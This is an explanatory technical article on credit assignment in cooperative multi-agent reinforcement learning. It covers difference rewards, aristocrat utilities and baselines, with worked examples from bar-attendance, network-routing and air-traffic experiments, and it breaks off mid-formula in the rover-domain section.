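# Difference rewards and counterfactual credit assignment in multi-agent learning

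## Why a shared reward tells each agent so little

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. At every step, each agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the cooperative form of the problem, all the agents then receive the same number, the team reward (or shared reward), which scores the joint outcome. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines the cooperative problem as one in which many agents each act on their own partial view and receive one joint reward.

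*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), a report from NASA's Ames Research Center, lists satellite constellations, planetary exploration vehicles, network routing and power grids as candidates for such systems. More recent work adds server clusters and teams of language models. A single learner controlling every agent would not have to work out which agent did what, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. Designers therefore give each agent its own policy, and must then solve the credit assignment problem, which is to work out how much each agent's action contributed to the shared reward. An agent's credit is the number it trains on, either instead of the team reward or in addition to it.

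Credit assignment also means working out which of an agent's actions over time produced the result. A chess program that loses after sixty moves has this problem even though it has no teammates, because it has to find the move that lost the game. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites one setup on software-engineering tasks in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments). With one score for the whole run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. A team has to work out both which agent and which action mattered, so if five agents take 64 turns each, any of 320 turns could explain the single score. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) studies both questions together in a team of language models, asking which agent's behaviour, and which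 step of it, produced a success. There is still little work on assigning credit among several language models; only 4 of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey address it. When the agents make only one simultaneous decision, the question about time does not arise, and G denotes the team reward.

### Noise from the rest of the team

Suppose 101 agents each add either 0 or 1 to the team reward G, at random with equal probability. One agent's choice changes G by 1. The other hundred add 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 (each has a variance of 1/4, so a hundred have a variance of 25). The agent's own choice therefore accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in the reward it learns from.

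If the agent adds 1 in one round and 0 in another, the team reward is higher in the round where it added 1 only 53 per cent of the time. It is lower 42 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties. Averaging over more rounds helps, but slowly. After 400 rounds, half with each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5, so the true difference of 1 is two standard errors above zero. The number of rounds needed for this precision grows in proportion to the number of teammates, so 10,000 teammates require 40,000 rounds.

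This case is easier than training because the teammates' behaviour stays fixed. In training, the teammates are learning too, so the averages drift while the agent estimates them. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes the rewards that originate in teammates' unobserved behaviour as spurious. It cites a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier, in which two independent learners with three actions each failed on an apparently trivial problem because neither could distinguish its partner's exploration from randomness in the environment.

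*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives a general proof that the noise grows with the number of agents. It compares a learner that uses the value of the team's actual joint action with one whose score already averages over what its teammates might do. The excess variance in the first learner's updates is of an order that rises linearly with the number of agents. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured the variance in a congestion game simple enough to compute the exact gradient, and found that it rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. The paper calls this almost linear, though a 640-fold rise for a 300-fold larger team is somewhat steeper than proportional.

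Yang and Liu also trained teams to assign computing jobs to servers. With 2 agents, two standard algorithms that learn from the shared return (MAPPO and IPPO) performed about as well as Yang and Liu's method. With 10 agents, the standard algorithms scored about −29, compared with −9.7 for Yang and Liu's method, and at the largest scales they failed to converge. Yang and Liu's method also uses an engineering model of what good server loads look like, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

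The learning signal can also vanish without any growth in noise. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe et al., 2017) analyzes a case where N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and the team earns a reward of 1 only if all of them choose 1. A single sampled update points in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, which is about one in a thousand for ten agents. In nearly every round, the reward is zero and no agent learns anything. The variance of the update falls as the team grows, but the expected update falls faster.

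### Free-riding

Under a team reward, an idle agent receives as much as a busy one. Sunehag and colleagues call the result the "lazy agent" problem and illustrate it with a two-player soccer team trained on the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the weaker player's shots lead to worse outcomes on average, so it learns to stop shooting and, without practice, never improves. They found such laziness even when one central learner controlled both agents.

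The same problem appears in teams of language models. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), training with a shared final reward updates all agents as if they had contributed equally, even when one does most of the work. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in ReMA, where one agent plans, another carries out the reasoning, and every turn of both receives the same outcome signal. They measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how far the predictions for the next message shifted. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence shrank markedly afterward, and it often returned blanks or a summary of the plan. Accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, fell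 from 75.0 to 74.4, but a drop that small could easily be chance, so the loss of influence is the better evidence.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the laziness not to the shared reward but to a term in the training objective that divides by the number of turns. When two conversations have the same final reward, this term tends to give the shorter one a larger update per turn, and conversations with a lazy agent are shorter. Removing the term reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

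Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, avoided having to divide credit among agents when it trained the "agent swarm" in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), where an orchestrator hands out subtasks to sub-agents that work in parallel. The company froze the sub-agents and trained only the orchestrator, citing "credit assignment ambiguity": a correct final answer does not guarantee that every sub-agent did its part well, and a wrong one does not mean that all of them failed. As a result, the sub-agents learn nothing from working in the team. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, records Moonshot's figures of up to 100 sub-agents for this system and 300 for its successor, so a team of 101 agents, counting the orchestrator, is no longer hypothetical.

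### How a policy learns from a reward

Many of the methods for computing credit plug into one family of training algorithms, policy gradients. A policy π has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. In situation s the agent samples an action a and then waits for the return R, the total reward that follows (for a single decision, R is just G). The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, then changes the parameters by

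θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make the chosen action more likely, and α is a small step size. A high return R produces a large update towards the action. In a team, R is the same for everyone, so the agent that helped and the agent that got in the way both receive updates of the same sign, and only averaging over many rounds can distinguish their contributions.

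Subtracting a baseline b makes the averaging quicker:

θ ← θ + α · (R − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

If b is the usual return in situation s, the agent moves towards actions that turned out better than usual and away from those that turned out worse. Amato gives the condition for doing this safely, which is that b must not depend on the action. The reason takes one line. On average over the agent's own choices, the baseline contributes

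Σₐ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because π times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of π itself. The second holds because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So the baseline changes how much the update varies from round to round but not its average. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a baseline that slightly violates the condition. The training generates several responses to each problem and subtracts their mean reward, which includes the reward of the response being evaluated. In the plain algorithm above, this shrinks the average update (by one eighth, for eight responses) without changing its direction.

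In a team, the condition still lets an agent's baseline depend on the other agents' actions, though not on its own. Kuba and colleagues state the result for any function of the situation and the other agents' actions, assuming each agent draws its action independently once the situation is fixed.

The example of the 101 agents shows how much a baseline can reduce the noise in each agent's update. Let each policy have one parameter, in the standard logistic form, so that at even odds ∇ log π equals +½ after a 1 and −½ after a 0. Ignoring the step size, the average update is 0.25 under every permissible baseline. The update's standard deviation is about 25 with no baseline and 2.5 with a baseline of 50.5, the average team reward. It is zero if the baseline is whatever the other hundred agents added in that round plus one half, because every round then gives an update of exactly 0.25. The designer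 can calculate that baseline here because the team reward is a simple sum. When the agents' contributions interact, isolating one agent's effect requires calculating or estimating what the team would have earned if that agent had acted differently.

Estimates of this kind usually come from a critic, a model that learns to predict the return. One common version predicts it from the situation alone:

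V(s) ≈ average of R, starting from s

Another, Q(s, a), predicts it from the situation and the action together. Training nudges each prediction towards the reward that arrived plus the prediction for the next situation, so the critic need not wait for the end of the task. The difference between the two predictions is the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action was better than what the policy does on average. If a is the joint action of all the agents, every agent receives the same advantage. This number accounts for how easy or hard the situation was, but it doesn't show which agent made the difference.

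### Two demands on credit

A more personal reward is easy to devise but can easily encourage the wrong behaviour. Soccer players rewarded only for their own goals, for example, have no reason to pass. Wolpert and Tumer had in mind the tragedy of the commons, where individual greed lowers the welfare of the whole. They asked for private rewards that each agent can realistically hope to maximise and that lead the agents together to maximise the system's reward.

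An agent's credit signal must meet two requirements. It must not reward actions that hurt the team, and the effect of the agent's own action must be detectable in it despite the noise. Wolpert and Tumer call the exact versions of these properties factored and learnable. The team reward trivially meets the first requirement because it is what the designer wants, but in a large team it fails the second. Rewarding individual output tends to meet the second and fail the first. *Kimi K2.5* contains a small example of failing the first requirement. With a bonus for starting sub-agents, the orchestrator could earn reward by starting many of them without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot added a second bonus for finished subtasks and phased out both during training.

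Both demands matter even in a problem with two agents and three sites. Each agent chooses one site without knowing the other's choice. Site A yields 10 and site B yields 4, whether one agent or both go there. Site C yields 12, but only if both agents go there. The team reward G is the sum of what the sites yield.

| | Second agent at A | Second agent at B | Second agent at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent at A** | 10 | 14 | 10 |
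| **First agent at B** | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| **First agent at C** | 10 | 4 | 12 |

The team's highest possible reward is 14, with one agent at A and the other at B. A reward of 10 is ambiguous because the team receives it when both agents are at A and also when one works at A while the other waits alone at C. In the second case, the idle agent still receives 10. An agent at B receives 14 or 4, depending entirely on its teammate. Two agents at C earn 12. If only one leaves, the reward drops to 10 or 4, so they can reach 14 only if both move at once, one to A and the other to B.

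## Wonderful life and aristocrat utilities, 1998 to 2001

An obvious private reward for the three-site problem is a share of what each site yields. Suppose an agent alone at a site keeps the whole yield and two agents at the same site split it equally. Site A is then the best choice whatever the teammate does. With the teammate at A, an agent receives 5 at A, 4 at B and 0 at C. With the teammate at B, it receives 10, 2 and 0, and with the teammate at C it receives 10, 4 and 6. Both agents therefore go to A, and the team earns 10 when it could earn 14, even though the private rewards always add up to the team reward. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour traffic, where each driver's attempt to arrive quickly slows everyone down even if the designer's goal is the sum of the drivers' goals.

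David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer called the search for better private rewards an inverse problem. They started from the team reward G and looked for payoffs that would lead learning agents, each maximising only its own payoff, to a high value of G. Game theory usually starts from the payoffs and works out what the players will do. Wolpert and Tumer also wanted an answer that didn't require a detailed model of the whole system. As Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer point out in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (1999), a designer of software agents can choose each agent's entire reward, whereas governments can only add fines and subsidies to what people already care about.

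### Factored credit

The theory, as Wolpert and Tumer present it in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), starts from a measure called intelligence. Write z for the joint action of all the agents, zᵢ for agent i's own action and z₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The intelligence of agent i with respect to some reward U is the percentile of its action among its alternatives:

intelligence = share of actions a for which U(a, z₋ᵢ) ≤ U(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)

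The other agents' actions stay fixed, and the designer decides how to weight the alternatives. In the three-site problem, with the teammate at A and equal weights, going to A has an intelligence of 2/3 with respect to the team reward, because two of the three options (A itself and C) give a team reward no higher than 10. Going to B has an intelligence of 1 because no alternative would have been better. A lucky guess scores the same as a skilled choice of the same action, since the measure doesn't depend on the reasoning behind it.

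Credit is factored if, whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, the agent's credit rises exactly when G rises. An agent's intelligence is then the same with respect to its credit as with respect to G. Splitting the yield of each site does not produce factored credit. When the teammate is at A, going to A has an intelligence of 1 with respect to the split reward but only 2/3 with respect to G.

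Subtracting from G any quantity h that doesn't depend on the agent's own action keeps the credit factored. Let the credit be D(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) = G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − h(z₋ᵢ). For any two actions a and b,

D(a, z₋ᵢ) − D(b, z₋ᵢ) = G(a, z₋ᵢ) − G(b, z₋ᵢ)

because h(z₋ᵢ) appears in both terms and cancels. The credit therefore rises exactly when G does, and by the same amount. In their 1999 report, Wolpert and Tumer also describe every other factored credit. It has to be a function of G and the other agents' actions that increases with G, so a designer may also stretch or shrink the credit by a positive factor that depends on the teammates.

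Learning can stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own credit by changing its action alone. If the credit is factored, no agent can raise G that way either. Two agents at site A are not at an equilibrium, since either can raise its credit by moving to B. Two agents at C are at an equilibrium because neither gains by leaving alone, so the team can settle at 12 and never reach 14.

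### Opacity and learnability

The team reward is itself factored (take h = 0). The reason to replace it is noise, which Wolpert and Tumer measured in two closely related ways. Learnability, in the 1999 report, is the average change in an agent's credit when its own action changes, divided by the average change when everyone else's actions change. Opacity, in the 2001 paper, turns the fraction over and averages the ratio itself:

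opacity = average of |U(z) − U(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ)| / |U(z) − U(z′ᵢ, z₋ᵢ)|

Here z′ is an alternative joint action. The numerator changes only the teammates' actions and the denominator changes only the agent's own.

In the earlier example, 101 agents each add 0 or 1 to G at random. Redrawing one agent's choice has a 50% chance of changing G by 1, so the average change is 0.5. Redrawing the other hundred agents' choices changes G by about 5.6 on average. The learnability of the team reward is therefore about 0.09, and with 10,000 teammates it falls to about 0.009. If the designer subtracts what the teammates added, the agent's credit is its own 0 or 1. The teammates' choices don't affect this credit, so its learnability is infinite.

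Wolpert and Tumer connect opacity to intelligence by a bound:

E[intelligence] ≤ 1 − K, where K ≤ E[opacity]

When expected opacity is close to zero, K is too, and the ceiling on the agent's expected intelligence is close to 1. The agent may not reach that ceiling, because a poor learning algorithm can choose badly even when the signal is clear. Wolpert and Tumer say the bound is usually tight in practice, but this is an observation and not part of the theorem.

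Credit usually can't be both factored and perfectly learnable unless G is a simple sum. The 1999 report proves this with two agents that each choose a number, where G is the product of the two numbers. Perfectly learnable credit would depend only on the agent's own number. But whether a larger number helps the team depends on the sign of the teammate's number, so no such credit is factored. The same conflict exists in the three-site problem, where an agent's best choice is B if its teammate is at A, but C if its teammate is at C.

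The designer may therefore have to trade some of one property for more of the other. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, simulated 50 agents whose initial actions steered a system that then evolved by itself. Some low-opacity credits that were not exactly factored consistently outperformed factored ones. In 1999, Wolpert and Tumer advised putting more weight on factoredness as the agents approach an equilibrium, since slightly misaligned credit could otherwise make them settle in the wrong place.

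### The aristocrat utility

Since any h(z₋ᵢ) keeps the credit factored, the designer can choose the h that removes the most noise. The choice affects only how much the credit varies with the teammates' actions, not how it responds to the agent's own action, because h does not depend on that action. Wolpert and Tumer found that, under approximations they describe as usually benign, the h with the lowest expected opacity is the average of G over the agent's possible actions.

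The derivation is short if variance measures the noise, as it does in the later definition of learnability that Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari use in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (2003). Suppose the agent picks action a with probability π(a), independently of its teammates. For each action, the variance of the credit is the average square of

G(a, z₋ᵢ) − h(z₋ᵢ) − c(a)

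where c(a) is the mean credit for that action. The designer wants to make the average of these squares, weighted by π(a), as small as possible. For any given z₋ᵢ, the number h that minimises a weighted average of squared distances is the weighted mean. Apart from a constant, which makes no difference to the variance, this gives

h(z₋ᵢ) = Σₐ π(a) · G(a, z₋ᵢ)

The resulting credit is the aristocrat utility:

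AU(z) = G(z) − Σₐ π(a) · G(a, z₋ᵢ)

The aristocrat utility compares the team reward with what the team would have earned on average if the agent had redrawn its action from its own policy. The name loosely refers to this comparison with the average.

Suppose the first agent in the three-site problem goes to A or B with equal probability. The table compares that agent's aristocrat utility with a difference reward that subtracts what the teammate would earn alone.

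| First agent at | Second agent at | Team reward | Difference reward | Aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| B | A | 14 | 4 | +2 |
| A | B | 14 | 10 | +5 |
| B | B | 4 | 0 | −5 |

When the teammate is at A, it would earn 10 without the first agent, so the first agent's difference reward is 0 for going to A and 4 for going to B. The average team reward under the first agent's policy is 12, so its aristocrat utility is −2 for A and +2 for B. Both are 4 higher for B than for A, as is the team reward.

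The difference reward and the aristocrat utility differ in how much noise they leave. If the teammate also chooses between A and B at random, the variance of the team reward, averaged over the first agent's two actions, is 14.5. The difference reward has the same variance, so subtracting what the teammate would earn alone removes no noise in this case. The aristocrat utility reduces the variance to 12.25. No other h can reduce it further, because the remaining variance comes from the interaction between the agents, in which the first agent's better choice is whichever option the teammate did not choose.

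### The self-consistency problem and clamping

The aristocrat utility depends on the probabilities with which the agent currently chooses its actions. Training on it changes those probabilities, so the credit already computed is no longer the aristocrat utility of the agent's new policy. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem.

The three-site problem shows how this can do harm. Suppose the teammate stays at A and the first agent goes to B with probability p. The average team reward is then 10 + 4p, so the aristocrat utility is −4p for A and 4 − 4p for B. For any given p, the utility of B is 4 higher than that of A. But a learner that keeps a running average of past credit for each action mixes credit from different policies. If it mostly tried A when p was near 0 and B when p was near 1, both averages are close to 0, and the learner can no longer tell from them that B is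 better.

Wolpert and Tumer mention that there are ways of solving this problem but say that avoiding it is often easier. They replace the agent's action with a fixed one, an operation they call clamping:

WLU(z) = G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − G(default action, z₋ᵢ)

The difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action. It is also called the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. If the default action is to do nothing, the agent's credit is what the team gained from its presence, much as economists would charge people for the costs they impose on others. The credit is factored for every default action, because the subtracted term never depends on what the agent did.

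The default action does affect the noise. Wolpert and Tumer recommend a default as close as possible to the agent's average action, because G at the average action approximates the average of G over the agent's actions. The two are equal if G is linear in the agent's action, and the approximation should be good if G is fairly smooth. The agent may not be able to take its average action. For example, an agent that visits seven places equally often has an average action of one seventh of a visit to each, which works as a default only if the formula for G accepts fractions.

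To clamp an agent's action, the designer edits that agent's entry in the record of what all the agents did and evaluates G again, without simulating what would have happened next. The edited record may describe something that could never occur. When an action also influences what other agents do later, the designer has to clamp everything it affects. Wolpert and colleagues constructed a case where agents copy a leader, and clamping the leader alone led to very poor results.

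### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer tested these credits on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it is neither empty nor crowded. In their version, each agent chooses a night of the week, and a night with y visitors is worth

y · exp(−y/c)

to the team. This value is highest when y = c. The team reward G is the sum over the seven nights.

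In their first experiments, Wolpert and colleagues used 168 agents and c = 6, averaging the results over 50 runs. They compared three rewards: G itself, an equal share of the attended night's value, and the difference reward with staying at home as the default action. With the difference reward, the agents reached the best possible team reward. With G, they also reached it, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a variant where only one night counted, G took 1,250 weeks, more than 4 times as long as the difference reward. With equal shares, the team reward was very poor and fell as the agents learned. These results match the theory, in which G and the difference reward have the same equilibria but different amounts of noise, while the equal share is not factored. However, the agents used the same learning settings for all three rewards, and these settings may have suited some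 rewards better than others.

The next experiments, in Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, compared different default actions and averaged the results over 20 runs with 60 agents. Each agent had seven possible actions, each a set of nights to attend. The number of nights in the set ranged from one to six in different versions of the problem, and c rose from 3 to 15 to keep the crowding comparable. Each agent used a deliberately simple learning algorithm. It kept a running average of the reward for each action, with recent weeks counting more, and usually chose an action with a high average. A temperature setting controlled how often it tried the others, and Wolpert and Tumer tuned this separately for the shared reward and the difference rewards.

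With one night per agent and c = 3, the team earns about 3.5 if the 60 agents spread out evenly and about 6.6 in the best arrangement. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, which is worth practically nothing. Equal shares make this arrangement hard to maintain, because any of the 42 could raise its own reward from almost nothing to 0.26 by joining a night with three visitors. A fourth visitor lowers that night's value by about 0.05, so the difference reward for moving there is about −0.05. The difference reward for staying in the crowd is almost exactly 0, so the agent has no reason to move. If a night has only one visitor, a second raises its value by about 0.31, which is the difference reward for going there.

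Wolpert and Tumer tried three default actions: staying at home, attending all seven nights, and the average action, which for agents that attend one night is one seventh of a visit to each night. To compute the average, they assumed that every agent chose uniformly among its actions throughout the experiment, which becomes less accurate as the agents specialise.

| Reward | Team reward achieved | What an agent's reward requires (one-night version) |
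|---|---|---|
| Difference reward, average action | High in every version | Attendance on all seven nights |
| Difference reward, staying at home | Good, with a slight fall as agents attend more nights | Attendance on the agent's own night |
| Difference reward, attending every night | Poor when agents attend few nights, equal to the average action at six | Attendance on the other six nights |
| Shared reward G | Poor in every version, with a marked fall as agents attend more nights | Attendance on all seven nights |

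The default of attending every night works well when agents attend six nights because it is then almost the same as the average action. When agents attend only one night, the two differ greatly. The agent's reward then depends on how one more visitor would have changed each of the six nights it did not attend, so the reward contains the noise from all of them. The average action was also the least sensitive to the temperature setting. The shared reward and the default of attending every night worked only within a narrow range of temperatures, and even there they performed worse than the average action.

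Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents in the one-night version. The shared reward worked adequately for small groups but got worse as they grew, whereas the difference rewards were much less sensitive to size. Their sensitivity depended on the default action, so difference rewards are not all equally good, even when they are factored and less noisy than G. The default with the best results needed attendance figures from the whole week, while the default of staying at home needed only the figure for one night. A designer might reasonably prefer staying at home as the default when communication is limited.

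The bar problem is favourable to these methods because the designer can calculate the counterfactual without error. The formula for G is known exactly, the agents observe nothing before choosing, and one week's choices have no direct effect on the next week's reward.

None of these experiments tests whether learners can get stuck in a poor equilibrium, such as two agents at C in the three-site problem. Wolpert and colleagues tried to reduce that risk by combining the difference reward with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum. Each agent placed one of 20 items in a bin, and the goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, the average number of bins was 7.84 with the shared reward, 6.00 with simulated annealing alone, 3.52 with the difference reward, and 3.32 with the difference reward and annealing combined. The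 gap between the last two is within the margin of error, so nearly all the gain came from the difference reward.

### Packet routing and Braess' paradox

Computer networks offered a more practical test. Routers commonly send each packet of data along the path that is best for that packet, ignoring the delay it causes to other traffic. In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank (1998) gave routers a difference reward to minimize. It was the total delay in the network minus the delay that would remain if all traffic to a given destination disappeared. Each packet carried a running sum of the differences at the routers it passed, and its destination sent the final sum back to those routers.

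On two small networks, with 50 runs at each traffic level, routers with information on all current loads that used this reward achieved the lowest possible delay. Routers with the same information that chose the shortest path had delays 12.5 per cent higher. A third group, which predicted the reward of each option from the most similar past case, closed about 36 per cent of the gap between the other two. However, at each step these routers chose at random between the learned path and the shortest path calculated with full information.

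Under shortest-path routing, adding a link can even make a network worse, an effect known as Braess' paradox. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, explain it with two roads between two towns. Each road has a narrow stretch with a cost of 10x per traveller and a wide stretch with a cost of 50 + x, where x is the number of travellers on that stretch. The narrow stretch comes first on one road and last on the other. With three travellers on each road, each of the six has a cost of 30 + 53 = 83. A new link with a cost of 10 + x then lets travellers use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. The travellers settle with two on each of the three routes, so each narrow stretch carries four travellers and everyone's cost rises to 92.

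The first traveller to use the new link lowers their own cost from 83 to 81. This raises the cost by 10 for each of the three travellers already on the second narrow stretch and lowers it by 1 for each of the two left on the wide stretch. The total cost rises by 26, so a traveller whose credit is the change in the total does not take the link, while one who minimises their own cost does.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) later gave full results for four networks, one of which has the same layout and cost formulas as the road example. The table shows that network's average cost per packet, before and after the new link, for shortest-path routers with full knowledge and for routers that learned from the difference reward.

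| Load | Shortest path, before | Shortest path, after | Difference reward, before | Difference reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

In light traffic, the link benefits both groups. At a load of 3, it raises the cost for the shortest-path routers and lowers it for the learning routers. At a load of 4, it raises the cost for both, by 15.37 for the shortest-path routers but only 1.16 for the learning routers. Wolpert and Tumer report a maximum excess cost of 32 per cent for shortest-path routing across all the networks, but their results for the smallest network include a cost of 8.35 against 5.93, or 41 per cent higher.

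The learning routers again had help from a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the loads, which sometimes made the decision in place of the learner. A "steering" setting controlled how often this happened, and for these results it was 0.5, halfway between never and always. Without steering, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the network in the table, and worse than it on the largest network. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the difference reward is a better objective for a router than its own packets' cost, but weaker evidence that simple learners can optimise it unaided. No routers were trained on the total delay itself, so only the bar and bin-packing experiments compare the difference reward with a shared reward.

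## Rovers, air traffic and the choice of default action, 2002 to 2016

In the bar problem, the designer can calculate every difference reward from the attendance figures. Air traffic has no such formula, because congestion in any part of the sky depends on hundreds of flight plans and every earlier delay, and is usually calculated by simulation. Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, tested difference rewards on this problem with FACET, a simulator of American airspace that NASA developed and the Federal Aviation Administration uses.

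### Air traffic control

Tumer and Agogino placed an agent at each of several "fixes", points on the map that flight plans pass through. They did not make each aircraft an agent because more than 40,000 fly on a typical day, and learning with that many agents would be far too slow. Each agent's only action is to set how many miles apart aircraft approaching its fix must stay. A larger separation relieves congestion downstream of the fix but adds delay upstream.

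The team reward combines a delay penalty B with a congestion penalty C:

G = −[(1 − α) · B + α · C]

B counts the aircraft still in a sector after the time when most should have left, weighted by how late they are. Once a sector reaches its official capacity, C adds 50 · exp(0.3x) at each time step, where x is the number of aircraft over capacity. Most of the experiments used a weight of α = 0.5. When α was 1, delay was not penalized, and every method found the same useless solution, which was to demand such large separations that no traffic moved.

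The harder of the two test problems had 300 aircraft over four hours, with 200 passing through one congested point and 100 through another. Twenty agents each kept a running average of the reward for each separation and picked a separation at random a quarter of the time. To compute exact difference rewards, Tumer and Agogino had to run FACET once with the agents' real actions and once more for each agent, with that agent's action replaced and the other nineteen unchanged. Each learning step therefore needed 21 simulations, or N + 1 for a team of N agents.

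They also found a cheaper way. Nearly all the computing time goes into counting the aircraft in each sector, which takes FACET seconds, while turning the counts into penalties takes microseconds. So each agent estimated its counterfactual counts from past averages:

estimated counts = observed counts − average counts after this action + average counts overall

Suppose a sector with a capacity of 20 aircraft holds 24. It has held an average of 23 when a certain fix chose its present separation, and an average of 21 over all the fix's separations. The estimated counterfactual count is then 24 − 23 + 21 = 22. The congestion penalty is 166 for 24 aircraft and 91 for 22, so the method attributes a penalty of 75, before weighting, to the fix's action. The method assumes that the agents choose independently and that their effects on the counts are additive. Under these assumptions, the other agents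 contribute the same amount to both averages, so the subtraction cancels their contribution. A second version replaced the overall average with the average after a default action.

| Credit | Learning steps | Simulations | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 44,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimate, overall average | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Estimate, default action | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
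| Exact difference reward | 100 | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Team reward G | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| None (best of many random policies) | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

With the same number of simulations, agents that learned from exact difference rewards had a third less penalty than agents that learned from G, even though they had 100 learning steps instead of 2,100. Agents that learned from estimates did even better. They did worse than agents that had the exact reward and 44,100 simulations, but the gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be chance. Early in training, before the averages had settled, the estimates were no better than G. The scores are for the best policies the agents found, so they can be compared with the random search but are a weaker guide to how reliably the agents behaved.

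The estimates depend on each aircraft being affected mainly by one agent, and Tumer and Agogino arranged the fixes to make this roughly true. In *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) addressed flows where this does not hold, and improved performance by up to 20 per cent over methods that ignored the coupling. In another follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, agents could also hold aircraft on the ground or reroute them, and personalised rewards reduced congestion by up to 80 per cent compared with the global reward. *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* scaled to more than 35,000 agents by dividing them into partitions, which cut the time complexity by a factor of up to 1,000. All of these results come from simulation.

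### What stands in for an absent agent

The designer can't remove a fix from the map, because aircraft still have to fly past it, and so must decide what the agent's "absence" means. Proper and Tumer (2012), in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, used a separation of zero, meaning no control. The better of the two estimates above in effect uses the agent's average action. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe both removing the agent and assuming a default state or action as standard practice.

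For a single decision, every default action gives factored credit, but a badly chosen one can make the credit noisier than the team reward. We can see this even in the three-site problem by comparing the first agent's credit under different defaults when both agents again choose between A and B at random.

| Default for the first agent | Credit at A (teammate at A, at B) | Credit at B (teammate at A, at B) | Average variance |
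|---|---|---|---|
| None: team reward G | 10, 14 | 14, 4 | 14.5 |
| Absent, or alone at C | 0, 10 | 4, 0 | 14.5 |
| At A | 0, 0 | 4, −10 | 24.5 |
| At B | −4, 10 | 0, 0 | 24.5 |

With A as the default, an agent always gets 0 credit for going to A, and its credit for going to B varies between 4 and −10. An agent trained on this credit would need more rounds to learn the difference between its actions than one trained on G. The aristocrat utility had a variance of 12.25 in the same case.

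### The rover domain

Some team rewards do have formulas in which most of the terms cancel, and then the N + 1 evaluations are unnecessary. The standard example is the rover domain, a simulated exploration task. Rovers move about a plane to observe points of interest, and only the closest observation of each point counts. In the version that Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, use, the reward at each moment is

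G = Σⱼ Vⱼ / δⱼ

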